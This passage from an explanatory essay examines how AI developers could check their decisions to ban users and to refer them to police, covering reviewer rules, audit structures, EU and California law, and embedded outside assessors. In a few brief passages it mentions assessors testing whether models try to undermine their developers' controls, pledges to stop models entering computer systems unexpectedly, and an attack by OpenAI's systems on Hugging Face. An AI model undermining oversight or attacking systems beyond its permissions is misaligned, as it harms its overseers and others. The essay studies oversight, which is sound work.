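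If an account seems to involve serious violence, either reviewer alone should probably be able to suspend the user. An innocent user would lose access to a chatbot until someone hears the appeal, which is a small harm compared with helping a killer. This would be a poor rule for spam, because a missed spammer does little damage. For minor violations like spam, the company should either require two reviewers to agree before a permanent ban or accept one reviewer's judgement to save time.

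Referrals are harder because a company can't take back what it has told the police. In the earlier example, 500 users a year reach the last stage of review, and 5 of them are future attackers. If either reviewer can make a referral, the police will hear about all 5 in most years, along with 94 harmless people. If both must agree, the police will hear about only 5 harmless people, but the reviewers will miss an average of one attacker a year.

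With a third reviewer to settle disagreements, the company refers nearly all the attackers and about 14 harmless people. The third reviewer reads only about 90 of the 500 cases a year, which is little extra work. This seems the best of these referral rules, though the company also needs a default for urgent cases when the third reviewer can't be reached. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees and weighs the benefit of further evaluation against its cost.

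These figures, like those for the vote among 12 employees, assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. The last two columns of the table show the results if the reviewers are bound to reach the same verdict, right or wrong, in half of all cases. When both must agree to a referral, harmless referrals then rise from 5 a year to 27, although neither reviewer has become less accurate. If they always reached the same verdict, a second reviewer would not change any outcome.

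A company can reduce shared mistakes by giving the second reviewer the original conversation instead of the first reviewer's note, and by hiding the first reviewer's verdict. Mistakes that both reviewers make because of a misleading guideline are harder to prevent.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist known for work on nuclear weapons safety, has argued that adding checkers can also make each of them less careful, because they rely on one another. Suppose this reduces the share of real threats each of two reviewers spots from 90% to 70%. If either can act, they catch 91% between them, so the company pays for two reviewers but catches barely more than one careful reviewer would. If both must agree, they catch only 49%.

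A backup can also encourage people to take more risks. Each joint in the Shuttle's boosters had two O-rings, and Vaughan explains that NASA officially accepted the design because tests suggested the second would hold if the first failed. Engineers could then treat damage to the first as tolerable. Similarly, an enforcement team might ban people on weak evidence because it expects the appeals team to correct any mistakes, while the appeals team assumes enforcement had good reasons for each ban.

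Some people work more carefully when they know a colleague will read the same case. A developer could find out how its own staff respond by planting test cases and telling only some reviewers that someone else will check their work.

### Seven remedies and what they cost

The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?* (2004) proposed several ways to make agencies work together, and an AI developer could adapt most of them. The Commission inferred them from past failures and did not test them, so they are reasonable but unproven. The table adds some others and shows how each would reduce the teams' independence.

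| Remedy | Gap it closes | Independence it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One owner for each case | Nobody follows the case to its end | Little, unless the owner also decides the outcome |
| Shared case record | Evidence disappears between teams | Some, if reviewers see each other's verdicts too early |
| Rotation between teams | Teams misunderstand each other's work | Some, because people may later check their former colleagues |
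| Researchers embedded with enforcers | Researchers lack context | A lot, unless they keep their own manager and budget |
| Right to escalate a disagreement | Objections never reach the person who decides | Very little |
| Written reasons for overruling a recommendation | Nobody can tell who decided, or why | Almost none |
| Joint reviews after incidents | Each team knows only its own part of a failure | Some, because the teams may agree on a convenient story |

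The 9/11 Commission thought that each terrorism case needed somebody who could gather information from every agency, assign tasks and follow progress. Its proposed National Counterterrorism Center would plan operations but leave the agencies to carry them out. The commission admitted that this might still give one body too much power.

A case owner at an AI developer would need much less power. The owner could follow up on a late investigation, make sure someone watches for a banned user's return, and record what the police did with a referral. Other people would still decide whether to ban the user and whether to refer the case to the police. This would keep most of the benefit of a single owner without letting one person control the outcome.

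Vaughan studied air traffic controllers to learn why they had avoided catastrophe despite budget problems like NASA's. They have a good rule for handoffs. A controller who has no room for an aircraft says "unable", and the controller trying to pass it on has to keep it, so every aircraft has somebody in charge of it. A misuse case could likewise stay with the sender until a named person on the next team accepts it. This would cause arguments, as it does among controllers, but the sender would at least know that the case was stuck.

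A shared record would help when one team has evidence that another needs. In January 2001, an informant working with both the CIA and the FBI identified a leading suspect in the Cole bombing from a photograph of the meeting in Malaysia. The identification appeared only in internal CIA reports that the FBI agent on the case couldn't read. The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to be able to search one another's databases, with limits on sensitive details and a log of who had looked at what.

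That log would be especially useful at an AI developer, because the records contain private conversations. The system could also hide each reviewer's verdict until the other has entered one, so that both see the full evidence but judge it independently. But a company can share too much, and a reviewer who receives everything may miss what matters. After the attacks, for example, US officials began circulating practically every reported threat, however doubtful.

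Rotation gives people a reason to understand other teams. For example, a reviewer could spend three months with the engineers who build classifiers. A 1986 law required US military officers to serve outside their own branch to be promoted, and the inquiry credited it with making the armed forces more willing to work together. Rotation doesn't always work. When a busy air traffic facility in Boston merged with a smaller one, Boston's controllers easily learned to handle the smaller facility's airspace, but the first two controllers from the smaller facility who tried to learn Boston's airspace failed. A person who moves from enforcement into research should not audit cases from their old team for a while.

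Embedding researchers with the enforcement team would give them the context they lack, but it would not guarantee them influence. In 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the Shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Safety staff attended the meetings where managers discussed the damage but raised no objection, and the Shuttle broke apart on its return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that safety staff who did not speak up could not provide "checks and balances".

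Vaughan's chapter for NASA explains why they might have stayed silent. After *Challenger*, a presidential commission recommended a central safety office with direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and local safety offices still got their money from the activities they oversaw. An embedded researcher could avoid this dependence by having a separate manager and budget and choosing which cases to audit, while still working alongside enforcement for part of the week.

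People who have a right to escalate may not use it. The acting head of the FBI's Minneapolis office phoned supervisors at headquarters about Moussaoui but declined to go over their heads. The supervisors' own boss had heard that such a call might come but never received one. Junior staff at an AI developer may be even less willing to complain about their managers. Automatic escalation would be safer. For example, a case could go to a third reviewer whenever the first two disagree.

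If written reasons were required, an executive who rejected an investigator's recommendation would have to state whether the objection was to the evidence, the threshold or the law. This would take a few minutes. The main obstacle is likely to be lawyers advising against this, since plaintiffs might later use the document in court. But without a document, a company may be unable to show that it made an honest mistake.

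Incident reviews can draw the wrong lesson when they focus on individuals. After *Challenger*, the presidential commission put much of the blame on middle managers and inadequate procedures. Vaughan argues that it paid too little attention to culture and to the outside budget decisions that had put NASA under pressure. NASA made some useful changes, but budget cuts later undid several of them, and it lost *Columbia* 17 years after *Challenger*. To get more honest accounts in a joint review, each participant could write down what they knew, and when they knew it, before hearing from anyone else.

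### A team of four

A small developer doesn't have the resources for all of this, but it also has fewer gaps to close. If four people handle all the misuse cases, they can talk directly, and little evidence gets lost between them. Their weakness is that all four have probably heard about every serious case and formed an opinion on it.

Such a company could start without hiring anyone, by giving each case a named owner and a single file, and by requiring a short written explanation whenever someone overrules a recommendation. If it has ten serious cases a month and a second reading of each takes two hours, the second readings take about an eighth of one person's time. At the error rates in the table, the two readers would disagree on about two of the ten cases, and a trained manager from outside the team could settle those.

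An embedded researcher would be too expensive, but one of the four could spend a few days each quarter rereading closed cases they didn't work on, preferably without seeing the outcomes. This would be much less independent than separate research, since the reader would be judging three close colleagues, but it could still uncover a bad guideline or a threat dismissed too quickly.

Nights and weekends may cause more trouble. With four people, only one is likely to be on duty when a threat appears on a Sunday night, so the company needs to decide in advance what that person can do alone. This should include suspending the account. Before making a referral, the person on duty could phone a colleague for a second opinion, and go ahead alone if nobody answers and the danger seems immediate.

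## Checks from outside the three functions

A chief executive can cancel any of these remedies, and one who wanted few referrals could get that result from two teams almost as easily as from one. A check on this power has to come from people whose careers and budgets the chief executive does not control.

Several outside checks exist or are about to start, but most cover what AI models might do rather than how companies treat users. A useful test is whether a check would lead anyone to reopen a closed misuse case, such as the novelist's ban or OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

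### Internal audit and the three lines model

Many large companies, especially banks, organise their controls using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. Operating teams manage the risks their own work creates. Risk and compliance staff set standards for those teams, advise them and monitor the results. Internal audit examines the work of both groups and reports to the board, which can dismiss the chief executive.

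Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). He made a fuller case for internal audit in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Schuett argued that the board needs its own source of information because dangerous capabilities can appear in an AI model unnoticed and developers do not seem to follow best practice in managing risk. He focused mainly on dangerous models, but the same structure would suit misuse work.

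Detection and enforcement would be operating teams, and enforcement research could belong to the risk staff if it had its own manager. Internal audit would check whether the researchers had sampled bans fairly, whether they had told anyone that the guideline on real addresses was catching harmless writers, and whether anyone had then changed the guideline. It would not decide whether the novelist was dangerous.

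This works only if the risk staff are independent of the operating teams. At OpenAI, the lawyers and the investigators report to the same executive, so an internal auditor might be the first person to read a case who doesn't report to that executive.

Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on individual auditors recognising bad practices. An auditor who has spent a career on financial controls may not know whether catching 54 of 60 planted threats is a good result.

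An outside audit need not take much time. In the earlier example, 500 users a year reach the last stage of review before a referral. An auditor who spent an hour on each case could reread all 500 in about a third of a working year. There are far too many bans to reread them all, but a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate how many are wrongful. If the auditor judged 10% of the sample wrongful, the share among all bans would probably be between 7% and 13%. At 20 minutes a case, the sample would take about 130 hours. Investigators would also have to answer the auditor's questions, but they could do so after a case had closed, when a delay would put nobody in danger.

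Box-ticking is a more serious problem. An auditor who checks only whether staff followed the procedure will look for a completed form, the right approvals and a decision that fits the written standard. By OpenAI's account, the Tumbler Ridge decision did fit the standard, so it could have passed this kind of audit. An audit would be useful in such a case only if the auditor were free to ask whether the standard is sensible.

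Auditors also have a reason to make their own work look good. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* cites an exploratory study of the "impression management techniques" that heads of internal audit use when reporting on their work to the board's audit committee. A polished annual report could reassure directors who should be worried.

Even a worried board may find it hard to act. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. Auditors are better protected if they report to the board rather than to the chief executive, but less than the board's formal authority would imply.

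### Complaints, compliance officers and audits in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer than the other rules to requiring independent checks on enforcement. Three of its articles matter most here.

Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain about decisions such as the suspension of an account. Qualified staff must supervise how the platform decides each complaint, and software can't decide it alone. But the article does not require someone other than the original decision-maker to hear the complaint. It is weaker in that respect than the US rulings on parole.

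Article 41 requires very large services to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations. The head of compliance reports directly to the company's management body, which must approve the head's dismissal, so a chief executive acting alone could not remove them over a critical report.

Article 37 requires the same services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can't have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months or audited it for more than ten years in a row, and can't accept a fee that depends on the result. The company has to provide access to relevant data and premises. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to either adopt a plan to carry out the recommendations or justify not doing so. A similar rule would help enforcement researchers, because somebody would have to answer their findings.

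Because ChatGPT is designated as a very large online search engine, OpenAI must have it audited under Article 37 and appoint a head of compliance under Article 41. The designation does not give banned users the right to complain under Article 20, which applies only to online platforms, services that spread information to the public at their users' request. Features that let people publish things, such as custom chatbots, might count as a platform, but a private conversation almost certainly does not. A user banned over a private conversation therefore depends on the appeals that OpenAI chooses to offer.

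The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, so it is also unclear how much of the service the auditor will examine. The first audit report may not appear until 2028.

If the audit did cover ordinary conversations, it could also examine referrals to the authorities. Article 18 of the same law requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of a likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty includes threats that are not imminent, so it is broader than the standard OpenAI used in June 2025. However, it is unsettled whether a chatbot provider is a hosting service for private conversations, and the Tumbler Ridge user was in Canada.

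### Rules about catastrophic risk

Other rules concern much larger dangers and so leave out most misuse cases. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety chapter divides responsibility much as the three lines model does. Companies must decide who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives the board assurance that it is adequate.

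The code's main systemic risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and large-scale harmful manipulation. It therefore covers some misuse detection. For example, a company should have somebody responsible for whether its safeguards stop people who want help with a nerve agent. But the code does not help users who are wrongly banned, such as a novelist, and it does not settle who should decide whether to report a customer who may be planning a shooting.

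California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is similar. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that covers their internal governance and their use of outside assessors, but they don't have to commission an audit. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the model contributes in certain ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. Even a repeat of the Tumbler Ridge attack would fall below the threshold.

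The White House has obtained promises of outside audits, but these are about the behaviour of models. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story from December 2026, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to set up a safety team of their own and engage an outside auditor by 31 December. Both are meant "to monitor model safety". The companies will also announce a process for controls that monitor alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. The stated purpose is to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".

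A company could keep all these promises without showing an auditor any of its bans. It could read "model safety" to include misuse, but the published wording doesn't require this. The commitments are also voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

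### Assessors who work inside the companies

Outside assessors have recently gained much better access to AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic argues that because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, outsiders should examine the evidence and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators to own no shares in the companies they assess.

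The METR team at Anthropic has six members and uses company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors and says they will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), limits the first assessments to models "during training and internal use", so "monitoring systems" probably doesn't include the tools that look for dangerous users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment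 Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail on two of the projects.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Six people for four months; OpenAI must formally confirm what employees say before Apollo publishes it, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | Six weeks without payment; OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access |
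| METR | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

None of these projects involves rereading misuse cases. Transluce will see many transcripts, but they come from training and testing, not from customers' chats.

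Critics think the access is too narrow even for studying models. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

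An auditor of referrals would need those conversations and messages, because the written record of a case might contain only the final decision, and not who had objected or what they were afraid of.

OpenAI also decides what the assessors should look for. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessment, and one of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable if a report would teach criminals how to get round a classifier, but there is less reason to delay publishing a figure for wrongful bans.

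### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows both the value and the limits of outside review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions, so readers can take the published conclusions as METR's own.

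But this was a light review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had employee-like access. It also concerned misbehavior by Claude itself, not by customers. The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that METR reviewed has an appendix on monitoring how Claude is used inside the company, but the quality of that monitoring is not evidence of how well Anthropic finds dangerous customers.

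Another section of the same report did disclose a failure in misuse detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how classifiers meant to stop people getting help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Changing the threshold would have made no difference, because the classifiers never scored those chats. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but METR's review did not cover that section, and most of the press coverage was about the risk from misaligned models. Reviewers and reporters who focus on one kind of danger can easily overlook another, even in the same document.

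METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had closer access for this assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence.

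An audit of misuse enforcement would need even more redaction, because much of the evidence would be private conversations. Readers would never see the novelist's messages and would have to trust the auditor's judgement of them. They could still see how many cases the auditor had read, how it had chosen them, and how often it disagreed with the company. Transluce's arrangement could help with what readers can't check themselves. Its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can also hear disputes about access, and Transluce will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

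Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to be trusted in this way. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw its authority at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't withdraw its supervisor's authority.

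The objection about authority is more serious. METR can disclose its staff's friendships so that readers can allow for them, but disclosure does not remove the threat of losing access. An assessor that needs the company's permission to return next year has a reason to be careful about what it asks for.

Amodei's original pledge was broad enough to include misuse work, since the evaluators were to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. If Anthropic has a written rule on when to report a user to the police, METR could reasonably ask for a sample of the cases the company decided not to report. METR would need people who can assess threats of violence, a different skill from testing models.

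### When an investigator thinks the company is wrong

Employees know about cases that an outside auditor might never find. If managers reject an investigator's recommendation, the investigator needs a way to be heard without going through those managers.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) lets staff report concerns to a manager, human resources or the legal department, or through an anonymous line. It forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Some kinds of reported misconduct go directly to the board's Audit Committee.

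But the policy treats misconduct differently from disagreement with "business or policy decisions", which it refers to the team responsible for the subject. An investigator who believes that managers broke the company's written rule on referrals can report misconduct, but an objection to the rule itself counts only as disagreement and would probably go back to the people who wrote or applied it. Much of the known evidence about Tumbler Ridge suggests that the problem was the rule itself, so the misconduct channel might not have covered an investigator's objection in that case. OpenAI could fix this by sending disputes about serious threats to a board committee as well.

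The policy also allows staff to make lawful disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. Read broadly, this could let an investigator call the police without the company's consent. Few would risk it, since the lawyers may still be arguing about whether disclosing a customer's conversation is lawful. An anonymous line would be too slow for an urgent threat. It is better suited to reporting a pattern, such as managers rejecting every referral that might attract press coverage.

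SB 53 gives some employees stronger protection. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the concerns to directors at least quarterly. But the protection covers only staff who work on critical safety incidents, and only concerns about catastrophic risks or breaches of SB 53. An analyst worried about one possible shooter would probably have to rely on general whistleblower laws. These often protect people who report illegal conduct, and it is still disputed whether a company breaks the law by not warning the police.

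People also judge a channel by what happens to colleagues who speak up. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they believed their contacts with outside organisations were within the scope of their jobs. One had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face. They say former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

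The letter gives only one side, and none of the three describes working on user bans or referrals. But an investigator may still be less frank with an auditor because of the firings, since short answers are safest when the rules are vague. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that AI companies alone decide for now what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that the firings show the danger of self-regulation. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, so this is an advocate's view, but the White House commitments do let the companies choose their own auditors.

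Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator who complained that the people looking at safety systems also profit from them, now helps run Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that looks for AI risks. Marple told Bond that no meaningful regulation yet gives anyone "independent authority" over these companies. His complaint is now less true of model safety because of the embedded assessors, especially Transluce, which is taking no payment. It is still largely true of bans and referrals in the United States, where an outsider will probably see the files only if somebody sues.

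Hiring an auditor would answer only part of Marple's complaint, because an auditor chosen and paid by the company also makes money from the company. The EU's limits on fees and on selling other services reduce that conflict, but the company still chooses the auditor. A regulator could instead pick the auditor and charge the company for the work. The auditor would then not need to please the company to be rehired, though it would still depend on the investigators to explain what they had seen.
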